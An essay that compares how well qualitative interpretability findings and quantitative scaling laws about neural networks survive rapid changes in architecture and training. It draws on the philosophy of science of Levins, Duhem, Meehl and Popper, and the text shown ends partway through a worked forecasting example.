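# Do Qualitative Explanations of Machine Learning Systems Outlast Quantitative Ones?

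## Background: two ways of explaining a trained network

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems use neural networks. Designers decide how a network learns but not what it ends up computing, so researchers study the trained network much as biologists study an organism. Some describe the parts they find inside a network, while others measure how well many networks perform and fit equations to the results. The networks change every few months, which raises the question of which kind of explanation lasts longer.

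### Networks, training and architecture

A neural network is made of neurons, each of which takes in numbers, combines them and passes on one number, called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and every connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the usual description of how networks process images, in which early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

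Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction on some example, and a formula turns the error into a single number, the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece of text that actually came next. An algorithm then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss (the gradient) and nudges the weights that way:

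new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Repeated over trillions of pieces of text, this produces a working model, and at no point does anyone choose an individual weight.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide the whole system into four components: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The architecture is the fixed design, and training sets the weights within it. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters to every part of an image, while a transformer computes, for each word, how much to draw on each of the other words it has access to. Simon and colleagues, who want a mathematical "learning mechanics" of training, point out that researchers can inspect all of this. They can record every weight and every gradient, but there are so many, and they interact in such complicated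 ways, that the record explains very little by itself.

### Describing the parts, fitting the curve

Much of the vocabulary for a network's parts comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on thousands of hours spent studying the neurons of vision models, mainly InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular weighted mix of neurons). For example, one family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron in the family responds to a different orientation. The researchers gave seven separate arguments that these neurons detect curves. In the most demanding one, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it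 worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one image-recognition network, for example, a neuron detects cars by combining window features at the top of its field of view with wheel features at the bottom.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and no neuron is dedicated to cars any more. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose in tiny networks, one of which had five features to represent in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored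 more when each was rare, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks, and some of that doubt remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since neurons that respond to unrelated things can arise in other ways. They also treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

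Scaling laws belong to the other tradition. A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates loss to model size, amount of data or computation, and the basic form is

L(x) = L∞ + A · x^(−α)

where x is whichever quantity the researcher varies, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, A is the coefficient and α the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that power laws of this general kind predicted the loss of transformer language models, provided that only one of the three quantities was holding the model back. The exponents tend to be small. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computation removes only about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes about a million times the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical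 model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

A scaling law gives only amounts, whereas the account of the car detector describes what is inside the network without giving any amounts.

### What keeps changing

Both kinds of explanation come from networks built in a particular way at a particular time. The most visible change in networks is their size. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, collects the published figures for some leading open models. Kimi K2 (2025) has one trillion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) has 1.6 trillion. Training data have grown faster than suggested by a well-known rule of thumb from 2022, which recommended about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 32 trillion tokens, or roughly 650 for each weight active at any one time.

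The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, has changed too. For years the standard choice was AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update so that no direction in it dominates. Apte reports that the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with disclosed recipes have adopted Muon as their main optimiser, and *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another such model, describes the same choice. Changing the optimiser also affects what happens inside the network. Attention scores grow under Muon, so the Motif team rescaled the weights of any attention head (a unit that moves information between words) whose scores passed a threshold.

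Neural network architectures have changed more than once. AlexNet made convolutional networks the standard for images in 2012, and the transformer followed in 2017. The modern mixture of experts also dates from 2017. In this design, a layer contains many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. State-space models such as Mamba (December 2023) replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra (2026) combine Mamba layers, attention and experts in one model. New architectures can also interact with new optimisers. The title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) indicates that an optimiser can make it harder for a layer to divide work evenly among its experts.

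Finally, developers have added stages of training after a model learns to predict text. These can include reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. DeepSeek-R1, described in *Nature* in 2025, acquired much of its skill at step-by-step reasoning this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from size alone.

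A small experiment by Apte shows how both quantitative and qualitative descriptions can fail when a system changes. Apte trained a model of about 932 million weights twice, with the same settings except for a one-line change to weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights during training. The standard run reached its best loss after 374,000 steps, and the modified run after 264,000. A curve fitted to loss against steps in the first run would have given the wrong numbers for the second. The qualitative statement that more training lowers the loss was true of both runs, but it is true of nearly every training run that works. A qualitative description of how the weights changed in the first run did not hold for the second. In the first run the weights grew to an early peak and then shrank steadily, whereas in the second they settled at a roughly constant size.

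The last of the three main claims Olah and colleagues made in 2020 was universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found curve detectors in four vision models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), but all four were convolutional, and they called their evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year", but models have kept changing since then.

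### Olah and Jermyn on young sciences

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a short essay by Olah and Jermyn, is the best-known defence of qualitative work in this field. It appeared in March 2024 in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the series in which Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. Olah and Jermyn begin by observing that young sciences are mostly qualitative and become quantitative later. For example, people had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells, which took decades more. They think interpretability is still at the early stage, where even the idea of a feature is open to dispute, and that most of its researchers trained in mature fields whose habits may mislead them here.

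They worry most about the habit of relying on summary statistics. Their standard illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation, so a researcher who saw only these statistics would think the datasets were alike. But their plots look very different. One shows a loose upward trend, one a smooth arc, one a straight line with a single stray point, and one a vertical column with a single point far to the side.

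Researchers in a mature field can accept this because they have already narrowed down the possibilities. If only two theories of gravity are plausible, one well-chosen number can decide between them. A physicist in the 1800s couldn't have used this approach to explain why the Sun shines, because nobody had yet thought of the right answer, nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn add that single numbers are also popular for a more sociological reason, since they fit into a line plot and nobody gets into trouble for presenting them. They object when researchers define a metric and measure it with great care but only assert that it tracks the property of interest.

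Interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. They commonly grade the result with two numbers, the count of features active at once (fewer is better) and the share of the original model's performance that remains when the rewritten activations replace the real ones. To keep the active features few, the usual method applies a penalty proportional to each feature's activation, which also makes all the activations too small. Jermyn and three colleagues tried a penalty of the form (A/B) · tanh(Bx) instead. It pushes weak activations towards zero as the old one does, but it levels off for strong ones and so doesn't shrink them.

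Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the new method scored better on both metrics, often by a wide margin. But when the team inspected the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Far too many features were active far too often, and the most active were on more than a tenth of the time. Adjusting the penalty over a wide range did not help, and the team put the method aside.

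This is a good example, but it is only one, and it comes from an informal research note. It also supports a more moderate conclusion than "look, don't measure", because inspection revealed that something was wrong, but it took another statistic, how often features fire, to locate the fault. Olah and Jermyn would probably accept this, since they say that qualitative and quantitative work help each other and that the line between them can blur. They also admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. As a safeguard, they propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument.

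The field has since moved towards more immediate tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress by empirical feedback. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Durability still matters on this timescale, because a finding that takes a year to become useful may well have to hold for a newer model than the one it came from. Kimi K2, for example, came out in July 2025, and by October 2026 researchers were citing its successor, Kimi K3.

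Olah and Jermyn's essay does not address that question. They argue that in discovery, seeing comes before counting, and that a striking observation can be as trustworthy as a measurement. Both claims could be true even if qualitative findings went out of date as fast as fitted equations. The discoveries the essay celebrates, such as cells, spectral lines and superconductivity, have all lasted, but they are weak evidence that qualitative findings usually last, because they are famous partly for having done so. *Zoom In* includes a more mixed example. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three qualitative claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was completely wrong.

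## What makes an explanation qualitative or quantitative

Most claims about neural networks fall somewhere between the account of the car detector and the fitted loss curve. "Larger models have lower loss" gives no amount, but two measurements could refute it. "Loss falls as a power of model size" is a mathematical statement, but it contains no number. Asking how much each claim rules out is more useful than sorting them into qualitative and quantitative. Claims about a single relationship can be ordered so that each one rules out everything the previous one does and something more.

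### A ladder of claims

Written for model size alone, and with E for the floor, the usual scaling law is

L(N) = E + A/N^a

where N is the number of weights and E, A and a are positive constants. Suppose that E = 1.5, A = 20 and a = 0.5, with N counted in millions. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not realistic values.) Models with 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 million weights then have losses of 3.5, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.75. The three fourfold increases in size remove 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 from the loss, so each gain is half the one before. Any curve of this form has such a constant ratio. Subtracting one loss from the next cancels E, and dividing one gain by the previous gain cancels A, which leaves 4^(−a), here one half.

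| Step | Claim | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Loss depends on model size in some way | All four models reach the same loss |
| Direction | Larger models have lower loss | The 400-million model has a loss of 3.6, worse than the 3.5 of the 100-million model |
| Form | The curve is E + A/N^a for some positive constants | Losses of 3.5, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.9: the second gain is 0.5 of the first, but the third is only 0.2 of the second |
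| Exponent | The form holds and a = 0.5 | Losses of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9: the second gain is 0.6 of the first |
| Coefficients | All of the above, with E = 1.5 and A = 20 | A loss of 3.3 at 100 million weights |

An observation that refutes one step also refutes every step above it, but the steps below may still hold. Suppose a second team trains on different data and gets losses of 3.3, 2.4 and 1.95. Then A is 18 and the claim about coefficients is false, but the gains still halve, so the claim about the exponent holds. Losses also vary a little between training runs, so anyone making these claims has to state a margin of error, and if that margin is wide enough, no measurement could refute any of them.

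Existence claims are harder to refute than the table suggests. Four equal losses show only that size makes no difference between 100 and 6,400 million weights, and someone could still claim that the effect begins at a trillion. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, discuss a well-known existence claim, the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that every dense, randomly initialised network contains a smaller subnetwork that would match the accuracy of the whole if trained alone for no more steps. To refute this for a single network, a researcher would have to rule out every possible subnetwork, and a network with just 300 weights has more of them than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jeffares and van der Schaar think the evidence strongly favours the hypothesis. The goal was to find the subnetwork before training,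 but they report that years of work have produced no practical way to do so.

More steps are possible. The ecologist Richard Levins built models that assumed only that a function rises or falls, bends up or down, or exceeds some value. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, treated the results of such models as qualitative. "Each fourfold increase in size helps less than the last" is a claim of this kind, and it belongs between direction and form. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, later described precision as a matter of degree. A diagram of what flows where is less precise than equations with letters for the constants, which are less precise than the same equations with numbers filled in, and some models have numbers for only some of the constants.

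The line between qualitative and quantitative is partly a convention. Claims about whether an effect exists and which direction it goes are clearly qualitative, while fitted exponents and coefficients are clearly quantitative. Claims about the form of a relationship are mixed, because naming a curve gives no amount, but distinguishing it from a similar curve takes careful measurement.

### Precision, generality, vagueness and mechanism

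Someone who dismisses an explanation as "only qualitative" may be complaining about its precision, its generality, its vagueness, or its lack of a mechanism, and these properties vary separately. A claim is precise if it allows only a narrow range of outcomes, which puts it high on the ladder. It is general if it covers many systems, and vague if people could agree on every observation and still disagree about whether it is true. A claim names a mechanism if it identifies parts whose interaction produces the result, rather than only describing a pattern.

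Imprecision and vagueness are the easiest to confuse. "Larger models have lower loss" is imprecise but not vague, because everyone knows what would count against it. A claim can also be vague when the numbers behind it are precise, as an example from Levins shows. He wanted to measure niche breadth, the range of conditions in which a species can live, and found two formulas that met all his requirements. One uses the logarithms of the species' shares in different places or seasons, and the other uses their squares. He applied both to fruit flies from 21 collections in Puerto Rico. The first formula gives *Drosophila melanogaster* a breadth of 14.4 and an unnamed species, X6, a breadth of 13.9. The second gives them 10.5 and 12.0. So "*D. melanogaster* has the broader niche" is true by one formula and false by the other, and Levins said that neither was the "true" measure.

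Vagueness has little to do with generality either. The lottery ticket hypothesis is fairly precise even though it covers every dense network, and the claim that GPT-4 was an early form of artificial general intelligence is vague although it concerns only one system. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this claim with flat denials that language models are intelligent, and attributes the conflict to people using "intelligence" to mean different things, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency.

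A precise claim can also lack any mechanism. In a deliberately absurd example, Jeffares and van der Schaar took networks that showed two famous oddities of training, rounded the weights, and counted the primes. In both cases the count closely tracked the network's performance on new data. They then offered a mock explanation, that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data subtly favour prime-valued weights. This names a mechanism of sorts, but too vaguely for anyone to know what to measure. The correlation is real but would be useless to anyone training a different network.

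For a mechanism without numbers, ecology again has a good case. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through the Volterra principle, which concerns a pesticide that kills both a prey species and its predators. In the simplest model, with V prey and P predators,

rate of change of V = rV − kVP

rate of change of P = bkVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, k the rate of capture, and b the rate at which captured prey become new predators. Both populations oscillate around the values at which neither would change, P = r/k and V = m/(bk), so the average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so whatever the values of the constants, the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. If the prey is the pest, a farmer who sprays may be helping it. The argument explains why the ratio changes and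 in which direction, without requiring any measurements.

Whether an explanation describes a mechanism is also separate from how general it is. The account of the car detector describes a mechanism in one network. Nguyen's list of the field's regularities includes the observation that networks retrained on new data tend to forget the old data. That observation covers many more networks but doesn't describe a mechanism.

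Precise explanations are often less general, but they don't have to be. As Jeffares and van der Schaar point out, anyone with a network's weights can calculate every activation and gradient exactly, but this account applies only to that network. The law of gravity is both precise and general. In Nguyen's example, the gravity at the Earth's surface also holds the Moon in orbit. Nguyen thinks that deep learning has few regularities like this, and that they usually hold only in closely related settings.

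### Levins's trade-off and its critics

Levins's 1966 paper is the classic discussion of how these virtues compete. He was writing about populations that evolve, compete and migrate at once, and he started with what he called the brute-force approach, a model that copies the whole system. Such a model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of constants, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and even if they could, the answer would contain so many constants that it would mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers can measure and run a neural network exactly, so they face only the last of these problems.

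Levins concluded that model builders cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together, and described three ways of giving one up. Fishery biologists gave up generality and got accurate short-term predictions about particular stocks. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism, using simple general equations in the hope that the errors would cancel. Levins and his collaborator Robert MacArthur gave up precision because they wanted qualitative results in the long run. In *Qualitative Theory and Chemical Explanation*, Weisberg (2003) describes a similar preference in chemistry, where Roald Hoffmann and others recommend highly idealised models even though more accurate ones exist.

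A model that gives up precision still makes some false assumptions, so Levins needed a way to tell which results depended on them. He built several models that shared a biological core but simplified the rest differently. If they all gave the same result, he called it a robust theorem and trusted it more. He summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His main example was that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches. He derived this from a model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a simple genetic model with one gene in two versions.

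Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected both the trade-off and the method. Levins had defined none of his three terms, so they defined a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect. On these definitions, generality and realism can increase together. For example, a model of a population x might be dx/dt = rx, and adding a term gives dx/dt = rx + αx². The second equation includes the first as the case α = 0, so it applies to more systems and is also more realistic.

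Levins replied that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in every respect at once. His claim was that in the best models available, any further gain in one respect means a loss in another. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, reads the 1966 paper similarly, and argues that Levins saw no logical conflict between the three virtues and thought only that a model that maximized all three would be unmanageable. Levins also denied that adding terms always makes a model more realistic. "Plants need nutrients" is true and general. A model that replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium is more specific, but it describes plant growth less accurately because it leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium.

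Their other objection, to robust theorems, is more serious. A result shared by all the models must be true if one of the models is known to be true, but the agreement proves nothing if all the models are false or nobody knows whether any is true. Levins wanted the method for sets of false models, so it seems to fail where he needed it. He answered that each model consists of a core C, which may be true, and a simplification V, which is probably false. If C implies the result when combined with every plausible V, then the result follows from C alone. Evidence still has to show that C is true of the system. Weisberg defends a more careful version, in which the theorem is conditional (if this causal structure is present and nothing interferes, this result follows) and agreement between models does not itself count as confirmation. The Volterra principle passes this test, since it still holds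 when a limit on prey numbers is added to the model, and then a limit on how much each predator can eat, although the first change is enough to end the model's regular oscillations.

This answers the objection in logic, but in practice the list of simplifications is never complete, and Levins's own paper shows how agreement between models can mislead. A standard growth equation implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. Another ecologist, Egbert Leigh, had obtained the same result from a quite different system of many predators and prey. Levins still called the result fragile. The two models agreed because they shared an unintended mistake, which was that a high growth rate also made populations crash faster when they exceeded their limit. When Levins added a constant rate of death from outside predators, the relationship could reverse. Agreement is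 therefore weaker evidence when the models are similar, and four convolutional networks with curve detectors are much weaker evidence than four unrelated designs would be.

Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguished stronger and weaker versions of the trade-off. In the strictest, any gain in one virtue reduces the other. In a weaker version, the two cannot both increase at the same time. In the weakest, which is closest to what Levins meant, they cannot both reach their maximum at the same time.

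On the ladder, any network family with an exponent of exactly 0.5 also has one between 0.4 and 0.6, so narrowing the claim from the range to the single value can never bring in a new system. Narrowing always excludes some possible systems, but it may exclude no real ones. If every real network had an exponent of 0.5, the precise claim would cover as many of them as the loose one. Gravity is a case where the precise claim covers as many real systems as the loose one, but only measurement can settle whether machine learning has any such cases. The same reasoning weakens Orzack and Sober's example, because the equation with the extra term is more general only while α has no assigned value.

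### Hard cases

Claims about thresholds, such as "above a certain size, models can do arithmetic", are common but don't fit neatly on the ladder. The claim that a threshold exists is qualitative, but its location is a number, like a coefficient. A threshold also implies an abrupt change, and whether a change looks abrupt can depend on the measure. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but handles new ones well only much later. The improvement looks like a sudden jump in plots of accuracy, but Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work showing that it is less remarkable in plots of loss. A claim about a threshold is vague until someone names the measure and says how sharp the change must be.

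A ranking of methods contains no amounts, but it can rule out many possibilities. Five methods have 120 possible orders, and a full ranking excludes 119 of them. A ranking can still depend on numbers that it doesn't include. Suppose one design follows the curve used earlier, 1.5 + 20/√N, and another follows 1.8 + 14/√N. At 100 million weights the second design is better, with a loss of 3.2 against 3.5. The curves cross at 400 million, and at 1,600 million the first design is better, with 2.0 against 2.15. Whether the second design is better therefore depends on four coefficients and the size of the model, even though the claim looks qualitative. This may partly explain why, as Nguyen notes, researchers often revise their conclusions about which algorithm is best when they change the experimental settings.

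A count is an exact amount, but nobody fits it to data as they would an exponent, and it often marks a difference in kind. Levins mentions that in equations that advance in steps, a cycle of period three implies chaos, while a cycle of period two does not. Small measurement errors matter less for a count, since a cycle cannot have a period of 3.1. The decision about what to count matters more. The number of prime weights in a network depends on how one rounds the weights, and the number of features in a layer depends on how similar two directions must be to be treated as one feature.

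The most deceptive case is the claim that two quantities are unrelated. Taken literally, it sets an effect at exactly zero, so any other value refutes it, yet it sounds like the most modest claim because it only denies the bottom step of the ladder. Levins observed that researchers treat zero differently from other numbers. They test whether a coefficient differs significantly from zero, but never whether it differs from −0.017. The best estimate is almost never exactly zero, so anyone who took estimates at face value would conclude that every variable affects every other.

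Sometimes the difference between zero and a very small value matters a great deal. In the equation dx/dt = rx + αx², with r positive, a population grows without limit if α = 0 but levels off at −r/α if α is even slightly negative. Over a short period, the two cases may be impossible to tell apart. A researcher who reports that two quantities are unrelated has usually shown only that the effect was smaller than some amount over the range tested. Others can check the claim on a larger model only if the report gives both the amount and the range.

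## The argument that weaker claims last longer

A weaker claim can stay true through more changes than a stronger one. For example, "larger models have lower loss" can remain true under a new optimiser that alters every constant in the fitted curve. A theorem of probability supports part of this reasoning, but the theorem is much weaker than the conclusion that qualitative explanations last longer in general.

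### What a claim has to survive

A claim can survive in three ways, from strongest to weakest. In the first, it holds unchanged, with the same numbers (if it has any) and the same margin of error. In the second, it holds approximately, within limits, and people still use it where the errors are small enough for their purpose. In the third, researchers still use the term but have given up the claim that made it interesting.

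In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1978) described how a word can stay in use while the claim it expresses changes. Psychologists often define a trait by a set of imperfect indicators. When they drop some indicators and give more weight to others, the meaning of the trait's name shifts too. This can be progress, since research is supposed to improve concepts, but the word's continued use is then poor evidence for the original claim. The meaning of "feature" could shift in the same way, because interpretability researchers still disagree about what a feature is.

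Each grade applies to a single step of the ladder, so saying that "the scaling law survived" can hide the failure of its coefficients.

What the claim has survived also matters. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. He cares most about interventions, which change one variable, X, from outside the system so that any change in a second variable, Y, comes entirely from the change in X.

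Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ · water + a₂ · fertiliser + error

The equation explains the plant's height if extra water makes the plant grow taller by about the predicted amount, because it then shows how height depends on things a gardener can change. It can do this without being a law of nature, even though its constants differ between species and it fails if someone floods the pot. Woodward holds that invariance comes in degrees, and that a generalisation can be invariant within one domain while having exceptions outside it. So the useful question about a fitted curve is which changes it holds under.

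Durability here mostly means that a relationship still holds when something it leaves out changes. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a blog post on the philosophy of causation, describes such a relationship as relatively "background invariant". For example, a fitted curve of loss against model size includes size in its equation but leaves out the optimiser and weight decay. It could predict the loss of a model ten times larger and still fail if someone changes the weight decay.

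New model releases are poor tests of it, because developers change the size, data, optimiser and architecture together. If a prediction then fails, nobody knows which change was responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, the French physicist and historian of science Duhem (1861–1916) held that a failed prediction in physics shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. Apte's two training runs come much closer to an intervention, because they differed by one line.

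### Duhem on detail and certainty

Duhem also gave the classic version of the argument that weaker claims last longer. He compared the everyday statement that in Paris the sun rises in the east, climbs and sets in the west with an astronomer's formulas for the sun's position. The everyday statement is true, while the formulas are only approximate. If instruments can locate the sun to within one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree), infinitely many different formulas fit the observations equally well. When better telescopes reduce the margin to ten seconds of arc, astronomers must reject many of these formulas, but the everyday statement remains true. Duhem concluded that physical laws gain their precision and detail by giving up the fixed certainty of common sense.

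Duhem had another reason for calling physical laws provisional, and it applies more directly to machine learning. A physicist who relates the density, temperature and pressure of oxygen has left out every other condition. If someone puts the oxygen between the plates of a charged capacitor, the relation fails, and the physicist has to add the electric field. The new relation fails if the oxygen is put between the poles of an electromagnet. Duhem thought no physicist could ever be sure the list of conditions was complete.

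Duhem's best example shows the middle grade of survival. According to Boyle's law, the volume of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its pressure. Measurements from the early nineteenth century agreed with this to within experimental error, but Henri Victor Regnault later built better apparatus and found deviations too large to ignore. During the same experiments, Regnault calculated the atmospheric pressure at the level of the mercury in his gauge with a formula that assumes Boyle's law, because the resulting error was far too small to matter there. Duhem saw no contradiction in replacing the law and relying on it in the same work, because he judged a physical law by whether it was accurate enough for a given purpose and thought it was strictly neither true nor false.

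Walker, in *Theories of Knowledge*, objected that an approximate statement can be true. Nobody calls a population figure false because it is approximate, and a scientist who states a margin of error claims only that the value lies within it. This weakens Duhem's contrast considerably. A formula that gave the sun's position to within one minute of arc for a certain century is still that accurate after telescopes improve. Astronomers using the better telescopes refuted only the claim that it was accurate to ten seconds. In psychology, Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, proposed a "good-enough principle" for judging theories that are never exactly right. If researchers say in advance how close is close enough, they can't later pass off a failure as an approximation.

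### Testing the premises

Applied to machine learning, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Precise claims depend on more conditions than vague ones.
2. Rapid change alters conditions.
3. So precise claims fail sooner.

The claim about conditions holds when one statement entails the other. Whatever makes "loss falls by 5 to 6 percent" true also makes "loss falls" true, so the precise statement requires at least as much. This rule does not extend to unrelated statements. The law of gravity is precise and holds very widely, whereas "the sun rises every day" contains no measurement but is false in the Arctic winter. Duhem's version avoids this problem only because it specifies "in Paris".

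Rapid change alters only some of the conditions that claims depend on. Since 2020, developers have replaced optimisers and added stages of training, but they still train networks by following gradients. How long a claim lasts depends on how often its own conditions change. Suppose a claim fails if any of its conditions changes, and the conditions change independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of changing in a year, a claim with one condition has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, and a claim with ten conditions has about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the power 10). But if the ten conditions each have only a 1 percent chance of changing, the claim with ten conditions also has about a 90 percent chance of lasting. The statement "this circuit uses attention to move information between words" contains no number, but it depends on attention, which state-space models such as Mamba replace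 with a different mechanism.

Developers would also probably abandon an architecture whose loss went up as they made it larger, and few people outside the company would hear of it. The claim that larger models have lower loss may therefore last partly because developers discard the systems that would refute it. That would make it a reliable guide to released models, but weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

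To conclude that precise claims fail sooner, one must therefore also assume that the extra conditions they depend on are about as likely to change as the others. This may well be true of many fitted coefficients, but it is an empirical question.

### The part that is true by logic

One part of the argument needs no evidence. Let V be the claim that loss falls, and let S be the claim that it falls by 5 to 6 percent. Since S entails V,

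P(V) = P(S) + P(V and not S)

so V is at least as probable as S. This holds at every date, so S can never outlast V. They can still fail on the same day, if loss goes up.

The proof would be the same if V and S were about gases or elections, so it provides no information about neural networks. Survival alone also proves little, because a claim can last just by being weak. For example, "The next model will have some loss" will outlive every current theory of deep learning. And the inequality applies only when one claim entails the other. The account of the car detector and a fitted scaling law are about different things, and neither entails the other, so we can't determine by logic alone which will last longer.

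In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper used the same inequality to argue about the aims of science. He noted that the more content a statement has, the less probable it is. Scientists want theories with a lot of content, so they cannot also be aiming for high probability. If they wanted only to avoid error, they could stick to trivialities. Popper wanted bold theories that had survived severe tests, and a theory that rules out very little cannot be severely tested.

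Meehl pointed out that Bayesian statisticians reach the same result as Popper here, though they disagree with him about much else. By Bayes's theorem, if a theory entails an outcome and the outcome occurs, the theory's new probability is its earlier probability divided by the probability the outcome already had. Success therefore makes the theory only 1.05 times as probable as before if the outcome had a probability of 95 percent, but 20 times as probable if it had a probability of 5 percent.

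### Why predicting a direction is easy

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, asked how likely a worthless theory is to make a successful prediction in psychology, where a typical theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. He argued that the true difference between two groups is almost never exactly zero. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Ninety-one percent of the pairs of variables had a statistically significant relationship.

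If some difference nearly always exists, only its direction is in doubt. Meehl imagined drawing a theory at random from one urn and an experiment at random from another. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, yet its prediction of direction is still right half the time. A small, noisy experiment will sometimes miss the difference, so a worthless theory passes less than half of such tests. As measurements improve, its chance of passing rises towards one half. When a theory predicts a value instead, better measurements narrow the range of results that agree with it, so a worthless theory's chance of passing falls towards zero. Meehl called this a paradox because better experiments made the tests harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology.

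The difference comes from the kind of prediction rather than the subject. Swoyer (1975) noted that theories in physics need not predict exact values, and Meehl himself mentioned that some predict only the form of a curve. Predictions of direction can also be hard to make. The Volterra principle gives only a direction, but few farmers would have guessed it. The prediction "the larger model will have lower loss" is at the other extreme, because even someone with no theory would be right more than half the time.

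Meehl's 1978 paper illustrates the range with weather forecasts. A theory that predicts rain sometime in April will impress nobody, nor will one that predicts more rain in April than in May. A correct prediction of rain on exactly seven days might be a lucky guess. Naming the right seven days would be much more impressive, since there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty. If the theory also gets the rainfall on each of those days roughly right, people should start to take it seriously, even if they suspect it isn't literally true.

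Theories that make only easy predictions can last a long time without succeeding. In Meehl's account, theories in the softer parts of psychology were seldom refuted, and people lost interest in them instead. One of his examples is the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. A review of 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that nobody yet knew whether this was true of groups in real life. The theory would still count as durable if durability were measured only by whether a theory had been refuted.

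### How much a successful prediction is worth

The trade-off between reliability and content can be measured. Suppose that a developer is about to train a model with twice the computation of the last one. One forecaster predicts that loss will fall, and gives this a probability of 99 percent. Anyone who knew the field would have given it 95 percent, so that is the baseline. Another forecaster predicts that loss will fall by 5 to 6 percent, and gives this 60 percent, against a baseline of 5 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

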